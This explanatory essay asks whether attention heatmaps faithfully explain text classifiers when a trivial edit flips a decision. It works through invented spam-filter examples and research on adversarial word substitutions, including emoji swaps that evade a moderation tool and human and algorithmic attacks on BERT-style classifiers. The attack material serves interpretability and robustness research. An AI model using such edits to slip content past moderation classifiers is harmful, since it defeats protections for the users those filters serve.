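# Attention heatmaps as explanations when a trivial edit flips a text classifier's decision

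## How attention weights become a heatmap

A text classifier assigns a label, such as spam or not spam, to a piece of text. Many classifiers contain attention, a step that takes a weighted sum over the parts of the text. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights in one sum add up to 1. Software can display them as an attention heatmap, which shades each part of the text by its weight. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the usual interpretation, which is that the bigger the weight, the more that part of the input mattered.

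Now take a message, and a copy in which someone has typed the word for a symbol:

> You have won a £900 prize.
>
> You have won a 900 pound prize.

Suppose a spam filter labels the message with the £ sign as spam and lets the other one through, and "prize" is the darkest word in both heatmaps. Either heatmap shows why the label changed only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's computation depended on. The pair is a useful test because whoever made the edit knows exactly what differs between the two texts. A trivial edit is one like this, which changes one or a few tokens but not the meaning or the correct label. A flip is a change in the predicted label.

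The pair is invented, but it closely resembles real messages. Hugging Face's *sms spam collection*, a public set of labelled text messages, includes a spam message offering a "£900 prize reward". Sample messages from the same collection at the UCI Machine Learning Repository use "GBP" instead of the pound sign, and one has "L2,000". People can make the same kind of swap with emoji. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) lists replacing an emoji with a synonymous word among the edits that change neither the sentiment nor the topic of a text.

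Classifiers' outputs can change a lot under such swaps. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote short test sentences in which an emoji replaces a word, and matched them with versions that spell the word out. One set of sentences expresses hatred of a group of people, with an emoji in place of the group's name. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google Jigsaw, classified 14% of these correctly, compared with 98% when the name was written out. These percentages are totals and don't record individual flips, but it is hard to see how matched sentences could produce such a large gap without many flips.

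### Tokens

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* that a vocabulary of whole words always has gaps, because new words keep appearing however much text one collects, and that a model can cover new words by combining pieces of words. BERT, the transformer model on which many text classifiers build, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Masked Language Models*. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, covers more than 150,000 characters, including currency symbols and emoji. A vocabulary of BERT's size therefore can't have a separate token for every symbol someone might type.

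For the message about the prize, a tokenizer might produce "£" and "900" before the edit, and "900" and "pound" after it. The edit replaces "£" with "pound" and moves "900" one place to the left. BERT adds position information to each token's vector, so an edit that a person would call a single substitution changes the model's input at two places.

### Pooling attention

Pooling attention is a single layer that combines all the token vectors of a text into one vector for the classifier. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, a paper that argues against reading the weights as explanations, set out a standard version. For a text of T tokens it works like this:

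1. The model looks up a vector for each token, and an encoder turns these into T new vectors, h_1 to h_T.
2. A scoring function gives each h_t a single number. A common choice is v · tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q), where training sets v, W₁ and W₂. The vector Q stands for a second text, such as the question in question answering, if the task has one.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total: α_t = exp(score_t) / Σ exp(score_j).
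4. The layer adds up the token vectors, each multiplied by its weight: Σ α_t h_t.
5. The classifier multiplies this sum by a learned vector θ and applies an output function σ, which for two labels squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction is σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t).

In a made-up example, the text is just "prize", "£" and "900", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the products θ · h_t are 1, 2 and −1, the number inside σ is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × (−1) = 1.06, and σ(1.06) is about 0.74, which one can read as a 74% probability of spam. The heatmap displays only the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

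Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) teach the same sequence of scores, softmax and weighted sum for machine translation in *Lecture 8*, and note that each weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. Because no softmax weight is exactly zero, every token in a heatmap has some shade, however faint.

The encoder in step 1 determines what information each vector h_t can hold. Jain and Wallace mostly used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that runs through the text in both directions and carries information along, so the h_t at the position of "£" can hold information about any other token in the message. They also tried a much simpler encoder that computes each h_t from token t alone. In both cases, the heatmap shows the weight α_t on the word at position t.

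Jain and Wallace open with an attention heatmap of a negative film review, which the model scored 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The reviewer calls the film a waste of time, and the word "waste" stands out in the heatmap. Jain and Wallace remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the score.

### Self-attention

Most current classifiers of this sort are transformers, which use self-attention to compute a separate weighted sum over the text for each token. In *Transformers*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe this calculation using three vectors per token, called the query, key and value. The model computes each one by multiplying the token's current vector by a learned matrix. To calculate a new vector for token i, the model compares i's query with the key of every token j. The score for each j is the dot product of the query and key, divided by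 the square root of the number of dimensions in those vectors. Softmax over all j turns the scores into weights α_ij, and the output for token i is the sum of α_ij times the value of j.

Their example is the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." In a shaded diagram of the weights for "it", the words "chicken" and "road" are dark, which makes sense because "it" could refer to either at that point in the sentence. This is also a heatmap, but it shows how much each word contributes to a new vector for "it", and no label is involved yet.

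One such set of queries, keys and values is called a head. A layer has several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and joins their outputs. It then adds the result to each token's existing vector and passes the sum through a small network. The next layer repeats the process on the new vectors. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every token can attend to the tokens after it as well as those before.

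For a text of n tokens, each head has an n × n matrix of weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that gives it. A message of 20 tokens yields 144 matrices, one per head, of 400 weights each, or 57,600 weights. Pooling attention yields only 20 weights for the same message. To draw a heatmap with one shade per token from the 57,600 weights, someone has to choose how to reduce them to 20 values.

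### Choosing a layer, the heads and a row

The choice of row is the easiest to justify. BERT's tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of every text. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes how the classifier uses only this token's final vector, so the token collects information from the whole text. In the last layer, only the weights in the classification token's row feed directly into the prediction. This row is therefore the closest thing a transformer has to the α_t of pooling attention, except that eleven earlier layers have already mixed the vectors it adds up.

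Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024) draw attention heatmaps in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*. Their classifiers, built at IBM Research, score each sentence from 0 to 1 for hateful, abusive or profane content. For each heatmap, they average the last layer's attention weights over the heads (12 in their small four-layer model) and take the classification token's row, which they treat as showing which tokens contribute most to the classification. In one example, "Those people are shamelessly bad indeed" scores 0.6120, which counts as abusive at a threshold of 0.5. The token with the largest weight is "shame", a piece of "shamelessly". Replacing "shamelessly" with "very" lowers the score to 0.3588 and flips the label, though few people would call that edit trivial, since it removes an accusation.

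Tillmann and colleagues also point out that their heatmap highlights tokens the same way whether or not the sentence counts as abusive. Attention weights have no sign, so a dark shade can't show which label a token supported.

Each head's row of weights adds up to 1, so their average does too, but averaging hides differences between heads. If one head gives "£" a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each, the average is 0.08, and the token looks pale. Mihaila describes the averaged last layer as the simplest attention-based approach, but keeps the heads separate. For each token and head, Mihaila records the token's weight in the classification token's row and the classification token's weight in the token's own row, which generally differ. With 12 heads, that gives 24 numbers per token. A small network turns these into one score after training on texts in which people or, for two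 of the three datasets, a language model had marked the important words.

Other methods also use the earlier layers or the output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, computed three maps for classifiers that detect biased wording in news sentences. Two of these are the last-layer row for the classification token and attention rollout. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, then averages the resulting matrix with the identity matrix, which passes every token through unchanged. This second step accounts for each layer adding to a token's existing vector rather than replacing it. Multiplying the matrices from all the layers gives an estimate of how much of each input token ends up in the final classification vector.

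The third map, gradient-weighted attention, multiplies each weight A_i in the last-layer row by ∂y/∂A_i, the rate at which the output score y changes as that weight changes. Even a large weight gets a value near zero if changing it barely affects the output. Unlike the plain row, this map can contain negative numbers, and its values need not add up to 1. The three heatmaps can therefore differ for the same sentence, model and prediction simply because they measure different things.

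Rescaling also affects comparisons between heatmaps. In one training step, Chen and colleagues rescale each sentence's weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A heatmap drawn on that scale always shows the token with the largest weight at full darkness, even if an edit cut that weight from 0.6 to 0.2.

### Measuring a change

To compare the two versions of a message, we need one number for the change in the output and another for the change in the attention weights. For outputs, Jain and Wallace use total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions and runs from 0 to 1. If a filter assigns probabilities of 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for not spam to the message with the £ sign, and 0.4 and 0.6 to the edited message, the TVD is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A drop in the spam probability from 0.51 to 0.49 also flips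 the decision, but the TVD is only 0.02.

Jain and Wallace compare attention weights using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The calculation first averages the two distributions, position by position, to get a midpoint m. It then computes Σ p_i ln(p_i / m_i) for each distribution p, and the JSD is the mean of the two results. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when no token has weight in both. If two tokens' weights go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.5 and 0.5. Each distribution then gives 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19, so the JSD is also 0.19. Jain and Wallace compared different weights over one unchanged text, where positions match automatically. After an edit, someone has to decide which tokens correspond, and people could disagree even about how to match "£900" with "900 pound".

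The leave-one-out score, unlike either of these measures, is specific to one token. It is the change in the prediction when that token is removed and the model is run again, which Jain and Wallace measure as a TVD. In the three-token example above, assuming an encoder that handles each token separately, removing "£" raises the weights of "prize" and "900" to 0.88 and 0.12 and lowers the spam probability from 0.74 to 0.68, so the score for "£" is 0.06. Scoring every token in a 20-token text takes 20 extra runs.

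A gradient score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to a token's input, which measures how steeply the prediction would respond to a very small change in that input. Computing it doesn't require removing any tokens, and one backward pass through the model gives the scores for every token. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed during this computation, so their gradient scores leave out any effect a token has by changing those weights.

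## What a faithful heatmap should show when a decision flips

### Faithful, plausible and stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness, both of which people want from explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, even if nobody finds it convincing.

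To show that heatmaps can help users without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the heatmaps had nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. Someone who could tell by eye whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap.

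A heatmap can also be accurate even when it looks absurd. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. For many of those items, a heatmap that left the question pale might describe the model well, though most people would think it was a mistake. Similarly, a spam filter's heatmap isn't wrong just because the darkest token is a currency symbol.

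A third property is stability. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Stability is usually compatible with faithfulness, because a model usually treats two nearly identical messages in nearly the same way. The two can conflict when a trivial edit flips the decision. A stable heatmap should hardly change, because the input has hardly changed, but a heatmap that reflects what the output depends on may have to change a lot, because the label is different. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed stability as one of two new criteria of faithfulness. They found that how faithful an explanation appears can vary substantially with the criterion, which is a good reason to use separate words for stability and faithfulness.

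Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that the conflict extends to every method that gives each input feature a weight. They wanted the weights to always point towards a change that would improve the outcome for the user, if such a change is within reach, and to vary continuously with the input. For nearly any way of measuring the improvement, there is a model for which no such method meets both requirements.

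The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a user wants to raise f by at least 1 and can move x by at most 1. From x = 0.1, moving up by 1 raises f by 1.2, while moving down by 1 raises it by only 0.8, so the explanation has to point up. From x = −0.1, it has to point down. An explanation that varies continuously between those two points must be zero somewhere between them, and there it gives no direction even though the user could still raise f by at least 1.

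The theorem applies to inputs that can vary continuously, and it excludes some models, such as linear ones. Text changes in discrete steps, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to replacing "£" with "pounds". But it still makes it hard to treat a sudden change in an explanation as a defect in itself, particularly near the threshold between two labels.

### Two definitions from 2026

Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with an explanation. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy that rests on assumptions, and that researchers still disagree about what some of these tests measure. Two other works from 2026 define faithfulness in terms of what can be observed.

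*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Its opening example is similar to the £ sign problem. When a language model gives different heart disease assessments for two patients whose profiles differ only in age, a faithful explanation of either assessment should mention age.

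To measure this, Mayne and colleagues show an observer (another language model) an input, the first model's answer and a related input. The observer predicts the answer to the related input, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

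If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A negative gain means the explanations mislead observers. Across 18 language models that explained their own answers in words, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

These were written explanations, but the same procedure would work for heatmaps. An observer would see the message with the £ sign, its label, its heatmap and the edited message, and predict the new label. If "£" is pale, the observer will probably expect no change and get the flip wrong. One miss wouldn't make a heatmap method unfaithful, since the gain is an average over many pairs. A trivial edit is also about as narrow as a test can be, and Mayne and colleagues think tests that vary only one concept at a time are too narrow, so they let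 related inputs differ in up to two features.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input. "Validity" requires that training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with masked tokens, so replacing "£" with a mask gives it a familiar kind of input. An ordinary classifier may never have been trained on masked text, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the role of the missing token.

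Replacing "£" with "pounds" is more valid than leaving a gap if the training messages contained both forms. Agreement is more of a problem for attention, because a weight of 0.15 doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the spam probability, or by how much. Testing attention weights against this definition therefore requires a rule that converts weights into predicted effects, for example that a token's effect is proportional to its weight.

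Both definitions allow degrees of faithfulness, through the size of the gain or the tolerance. Jacovi and Goldberg had called for a graded approach in 2020, arguing that any explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere, which makes a single counterexample easy to find. They thought it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs.

### How a score changes while the weights stay the same

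With pooling attention, one can work out exactly how much of a flip the heatmap could possibly reveal. The classifier computes σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t), and multiplying by θ can happen before the sum as well as after it. The number inside σ is therefore

S = Σ α_t s_t, where s_t = θ · h_t.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, write the score this way and call s_t the polarity score of a token. In a spam filter, a token with a positive s_t raises the message's spam score, and one with a negative s_t lowers it. The heatmap shows α_t but not s_t.

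An edit can change both. Let α'_t and s'_t be the values after the edit, with the tokens of the two messages matched one to one. The change in the score is

S' − S = Σ α'_t s'_t − Σ α_t s_t.

Adding and subtracting Σ α'_t s_t and grouping the terms gives

S' − S = Σ (α'_t − α_t) s_t + Σ α'_t (s'_t − s_t) = Σ Δα_t s_t + Σ α'_t Δs_t.

Call Σ Δα_t s_t the weight part of the change and Σ α'_t Δs_t the polarity part. Comparing two heatmaps reveals Δα_t and nothing about Δs_t. If the edit leaves every weight as it was, the weight part is zero, and the flip comes wholly from the polarity part. (One can also split the change as Σ Δα_t s'_t + Σ α_t Δs_t, which moves the amount Σ Δα_t Δs_t from one part to the other. When the weights don't change, both splits agree.)

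Here is an invented message of four tokens, "win £ 500 now", with invented numbers. Call the filter Classifier A.

| Token | Attention weight | Polarity score | Weight × polarity | Spam probability without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| £ | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.77 |
| now | 0.20 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.74 |

The products add up to 0.65, which σ turns into a spam probability of 0.66. Now someone replaces "£" with "pounds", which has a polarity score of −1 and gets the same weight of 0.15. The other tokens keep their weights and polarity scores. The sum is now 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.40, so the probability drops to 0.40 and the label flips.

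The shading is identical in the two heatmaps. "Win" is the brightest token, and the edited token is the faintest. The weight part of the change is zero, and the polarity part is 0.15 × (−1 − 6) = −1.05, which is the whole change from 0.65 to −0.40.

The last column of the table comes from removing one token at a time and rescaling the other weights, again for an encoder that handles each token separately. Without "£", the score is −0.25 / 0.85 = −0.29, and the label flips. Without "win", the score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the message is still labeled spam, with a slightly higher probability. The leave-one-out score is largest for "£", the faintest token (0.23), and smallest for "win", the brightest (0.02).

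Removing token k changes the score by α_k (S − s_k) / (1 − α_k). The change depends on both the token's weight α_k and the gap between its polarity score s_k and the whole message's score S. "Win" has a polarity score of 0.5 in a message that scores 0.65, so removing it changes the score little, however bright it is in the heatmap.

"Win" also shows why one shade per token is not enough. The filter would give a message consisting only of "win" a score of 0.5 and call it spam, but removing "win" from the longer message raises the spam score. For this reason, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that describing a token's role in a transformer takes two numbers. Its value is the token's effect on its own, and its importance determines how much that value counts beside other tokens. Their approximation of a transformer has the same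 form as Σ α_t s_t, with softmax producing the weights from the importances.

They also proved that transformers, at least without position information, can't behave like a model in which each token adds a fixed amount to the score. If a text repeats one token, the attention layer averages identical vectors, so its output is the same after one copy or ten, whereas an additive score would keep growing. When they fitted values and importances to three transformers trained on film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with word weights from a simple word-counting classifier, and the importances 0.34. If attention weights behave like importances, a heatmap omits the values, which are the better indicator of which label a word favours.

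A real filter could behave like classifier A and give this little weight to a token with a polarity score of 6, because the weight and the polarity score come from the same vector h_t through different learned parameters. If the vectors for "£" and "pounds" differ only in a direction that affects θ · h_t and not the attention score, their weights will be equal. Training can link weight and polarity, though. Sun and Lu analysed a simple model that feeds word vectors straight into the attention layer, and found that tokens strongly associated with one label tend to acquire both a strong polarity score and a high attention score. This depends on a scaling factor that the developer sets. If the factor is too large, tokens for one label can end up with high attention scores and tokens for the other label with low ones. In a well-tuned model of this simple kind, "£" would probably be brighter.

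### The argument from a flip

A critic who saw the two heatmaps from Classifier A might argue as follows.

1. The edit flipped the decision.
2. The edited token therefore made the difference.
3. A faithful heatmap shows what made the difference.
4. This heatmap does not.

The heatmap is therefore not faithful. Listing the premises together makes them look more alike than they are, and most of the dispute is about the third.

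We can check premise 1 by running the same trained model on both texts with all randomness switched off. It helps to record the probabilities as well as the labels, because even a tiny change in probability can flip a label.

Premise 2 seems to follow, since nothing else in the input changed. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, describes a test for it from Hesslow's work on causal explanation. If a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay, the fire also needed oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why this barn burned and others didn't. For Hesslow, a cause explains the difference between two cases if adding it to the other case would have produced the effect there, and removing it from this case would have prevented the effect here. In Classifier A, "£" meets both conditions. Putting it back in place of "pounds" restores the spam label, and removing it from the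 original message flips the label. "Win" fails the first condition, because the edited message already contains it and isn't labeled spam.

Still, "the edited token" is ambiguous, because a replacement removes one token and adds another. In Classifier A, removing "£" lowers the score by 0.94, from 0.65 to −0.29, and adding "pounds" lowers it by another 0.11. With other numbers, the new token could account for most of the drop, and then no heatmap of the original message could highlight it. In an LSTM or a transformer, an edit at one position can also change the vectors at all the others. Replacing "£" might flip the label mainly by changing the vector at "500", in which case the edit causes the flip but most of the change in the score appears at "500".

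Several researchers have endorsed something like premise 3. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, explanations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turned this into a test using adversarial attacks, small input changes chosen to mislead the model. They hold that an explanation is faithful only if it reflects the resulting change in the model's reasoning. Sun describes a similar test for written explanations, in which someone inserts a word that changes the prediction and checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. Critics object that this test measures only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

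A defender of attention has a better objection to premise 3. A heatmap explains one prediction, but the critic is asking about the difference between two. Miller treats these as separate questions. "Why is this message spam?" asks about one case. "Why is this message spam, but that one not?" contrasts two events that both happened, and a good answer leaves out whatever they share. Miller's example is an image classifier that identifies a crow. The beak, feathers and wings reasonably explain why it chose "crow", but not why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie", since magpies have them too. Similarly, "win" might be a real reason for the spam label without explaining the difference between the two predictions, because it appears in both messages.

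Whether that defence works depends on numbers that the heatmap doesn't contain. Classifier B, a second invented filter, has the same four weights. Its polarity scores are 3 for "win", 2 for "£", and −3 for both "500" and "now", so the message scores 0.15 and has a spam probability of 0.54. "Pounds" has a polarity score of 0 and the same weight as "£", so the edit lowers the score to −0.15 and the probability to 0.46. Classifier B's heatmaps match Classifier A's both before and after the edit, and its decision flips in the same way.

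| Token | Attention weight in both | Leave-one-out score in A | Leave-one-out score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| £ | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| now | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The defence succeeds for Classifier B, where the weights rank the tokens exactly as the leave-one-out scores do. "Win" deserves to be the brightest token, and the edit to "£" flipped the label only because the message was so close to the threshold. The defence fails for Classifier A because the heatmap is misleading even about the original message alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that the first major studies of attention as explanation looked for the tokens that mattered most to a prediction. That question concerns a single prediction, and "win" is a bad answer to it for Classifier A.

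An unchanged heatmap after a flip therefore isn't enough to show that the heatmap is unfaithful to the original prediction. To show that, a critic needs some measure of what each token contributed, such as the leave-one-out scores. But a defender has to concede that, for these two filters, the heatmaps can't answer the contrastive question of why the decision changed.

Premise 4 needs a rule for reading heatmaps. Softmax gives every token some weight, so without a rule one could always say that the heatmap shows "£". Premise 4 is true of both classifiers if the rule is that the brightest token is the reason. It is also true if the rule is to compare the heatmaps and look for the token whose shade changed, because no shade changed. The reader can see that "£" has become "pounds" only from the text.

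Premise 3 is too strong if it means that the edited token must be the brightest. A weaker requirement is that a reader who knows how close the prediction is to the threshold should be able to tell from the heatmap that changing "£" could flip the decision. Classifier B's heatmap comes much closer to meeting this requirement than Classifier A's. It ranks the tokens correctly, and next to a probability of 0.54 it should make a reader wary of changing even a pale token. Without the probability, the reader would probably expect the label to stay the same. The weights contain no information about the threshold, so it makes sense to print the probability beside any heatmap.

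### Flips and shifts in four combinations

A trivial edit can change the decision, the heatmap, both, or neither. A heatmap counts as changed only if the difference reaches some cutoff, such as a minimum Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after the edit, so some results will depend on the cutoff chosen.

When the decision flips but the heatmap barely changes, as in both classifiers above, the part of the change that comes from the attention weights is close to zero unless the polarity scores are very large. The two heatmaps therefore can't explain the difference between the predictions. For a transformer, this conclusion applies only to the weights shown, since weights in other heads or layers may have changed.

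When the heatmap and the label both change, the shift in weights is sometimes what flipped the label. Suppose that in Classifier A the word "pounds" keeps the polarity score of 6 but gets a weight of only 0.03, and the other three tokens share the rest in their old proportions. The score falls to −0.11 and the label flips. The polarity part is zero, so the change in weights caused the whole drop in score, and the heatmaps correctly show the edited token fading. "Win" is still the brightest token and gets brighter, so a reader who looks only at the brightest word will miss the fading. In other cases, the weight part may be tiny next to the polarity part, or may push the score the other way. A shift in the heatmap shows that the explanation responded to the edit, which is all that a test like Manna and Sett's requires, but it doesn't show that the heatmap highlights the right token.

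When a trivial edit changes neither the decision nor the heatmap, the result is what we would hope for from a sensible classifier and a faithful heatmap. But a useless heatmap that always shades the first word, or shades every word equally, would also stay the same. Edits that never flip the label therefore can't distinguish a faithful method from one that ignores the model.

In the remaining case, the decision stays the same but the heatmap changes. Researchers have often treated this as evidence against the explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg state the usual principle, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Ju and colleagues call this reasoning a logic trap, because the model may have processed the two texts differently. The shared label is weak evidence that it processed them the same way, since a model guessing at random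 between two labels would repeat its answer half the time.

They tested this with a model that shows which words it uses. One component selects about 20% of the words in a film review sentence, and another predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced up to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version for which the model selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. These results show that the selection can change completely, and a faithful heatmap would have to shift when it does. They don't show how often an ordinary edit has this effect, because the search looked for the worst case.

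The same thing can happen in Classifier A. "500" and "now" both have a polarity score of −1, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the score. If an edit changed their weights from 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.05 and 0.40, the spam probability would stay at 0.66, but "now" would become as dark as "win". The leave-one-out score of "now" would rise from 0.09 to 0.19, and that of "500" would fall from 0.11 to 0.02. The heatmap should change in this case because the prediction depends on different tokens after the edit.

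## Edits made by people, and when an edit is trivial

The argument from a flip depends on the edit being trivial, meaning that the correct label stays the same. That is easy to accept when "£900" becomes "900 pound", but a small edit can also change the correct label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word, but a sentiment classifier should change its prediction, so the flip isn't an error.

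Whether an edit is trivial also depends on the task. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (Gao and Oates, 2019) describes an attack on a BERT model that classifies sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. The attack changed one token per sentence, sometimes replacing "and" with a comma. The model labeled "i walk and dana runs" acceptable but "i walk, dana runs" unacceptable. The same swap in "dana walking and leslie running" changed the label from unacceptable to acceptable.

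A spam filter or a sentiment classifier should ignore both edits. For a classifier that judges grammar, the first edit matters, because many editors object to joining two full clauses with a comma. The flip after the second edit is harder to defend, since neither version is a full sentence. Gao and Oates concede that their edited sentences are unlikely to be acceptable English, but conclude that the classifier is easy to confuse.

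### People editing film reviews

Checking whether an edit kept the correct label requires asking readers. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, one of the few studies in which people made the edits. They gave 43 crowdworkers four IMDb film reviews each, which yielded 170 usable edited reviews. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and it correctly labelled 93.8% of IMDb test reviews as positive or negative.

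The participants tried to flip the label by replacing individual words, without adding or deleting any. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of changes they saw the classifier's new prediction, and they had to submit at least 15 rounds before moving on to the next review. They flipped the label of 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in an earlier practice task without the instruction to preserve meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers at the constrained task.

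Mozes and colleagues then asked a separate group of people to rate the sentiment of each edited review from 1 to 5, and counted an average below 3 as negative and above 3 as positive. Of the edited reviews that flipped the classifier, 58% kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that failed to flip it. The people who edited the reviews seem to have often flipped the classifier by changing what the review said, despite their instructions.

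Four published algorithms attacked the same classifier on the same reviews:

| Who made the edits | Reviews flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Average queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The last column covers only flips that kept the sentiment. For people, it excludes the queries the software made to highlight words for them. Multiplying the first two percentages suggests people found a sentiment-preserving flip for about 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. People needed far fewer attempts but were no better than the best algorithm at keeping the correct label.

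The edits in a valid flip can look ordinary. In one example, a reviewer wondered how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen. A participant replaced "boggles" with "amazes" and "dullest" with "simplest", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Readers rated the sentiment of the edited review 1.4 on average, lower than the 1.9 they gave the original.

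For the other 42% of flips, the classifier's new label matched the readers' judgment. Suppose the darkest shade in the heatmap of one of those reviews moved from a harsh word to the kinder word that replaced it. We would have no reason to call the heatmap unstable or misleading, because the review had become kinder.

Even in this study, most of the valid flips took more than a trivial edit. People replaced 7.5% of the words on average, or 15 words in a 200-word review. With that many replacements, nobody knows in advance which one mattered, so the pair of texts lacks the main advantage of the £ sign example.

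The study also doesn't show how well attention heatmaps perform, because its interface shaded each word by how much the classifier's confidence changed when an out-of-vocabulary token replaced it, not by attention. This measure is closely related to the leave-one-out score. Participants could switch the shading off, but it would have drawn those who used it to words that the prediction depended on. By contrast, someone who types "pounds" because their keyboard lacks a £ sign hasn't picked that token for its effect on the classifier. The two kinds of edit may therefore differ in how often they cause flips and in how often a heatmap highlights the edited token.

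### How rare valid flips can be

Estimates of how many automated flips are valid vary widely. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) cites a finding that 90% of automated attacks changed the meaning of the text or confused annotators. This figure and TextFooler's 93% in the table above can both be right, because TextFooler's requires only that readers still judge a review positive or negative overall, as they did before the edit. An edit can preserve that judgement and still change the meaning or produce nonsense.

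You and Lowd's own examples show both problems. One algorithm replaced "bad" with "good" in a sentence that ended by calling something a bad sign. Another replaced "refreshing" with "axerophthol", a name for vitamin A. They propose having an algorithm find a promising word and a person choose the final wording. In one example, about friends on a road trip with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink", the algorithm replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate". A person instead wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which flipped the label from positive (62%) to negative (83%). You and Lowd say this keeps the meaning, but "cheap" is arguably a small insult, which would make the correct label less clear.

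The HotFlip study gives a base rate under stricter rules. HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. For replacing token a with token b at position i, the estimated increase in the loss is

∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a),

where x_i(a) is the input that indicates whether token a is at position i. One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, and a search then looks for swaps that work well together.

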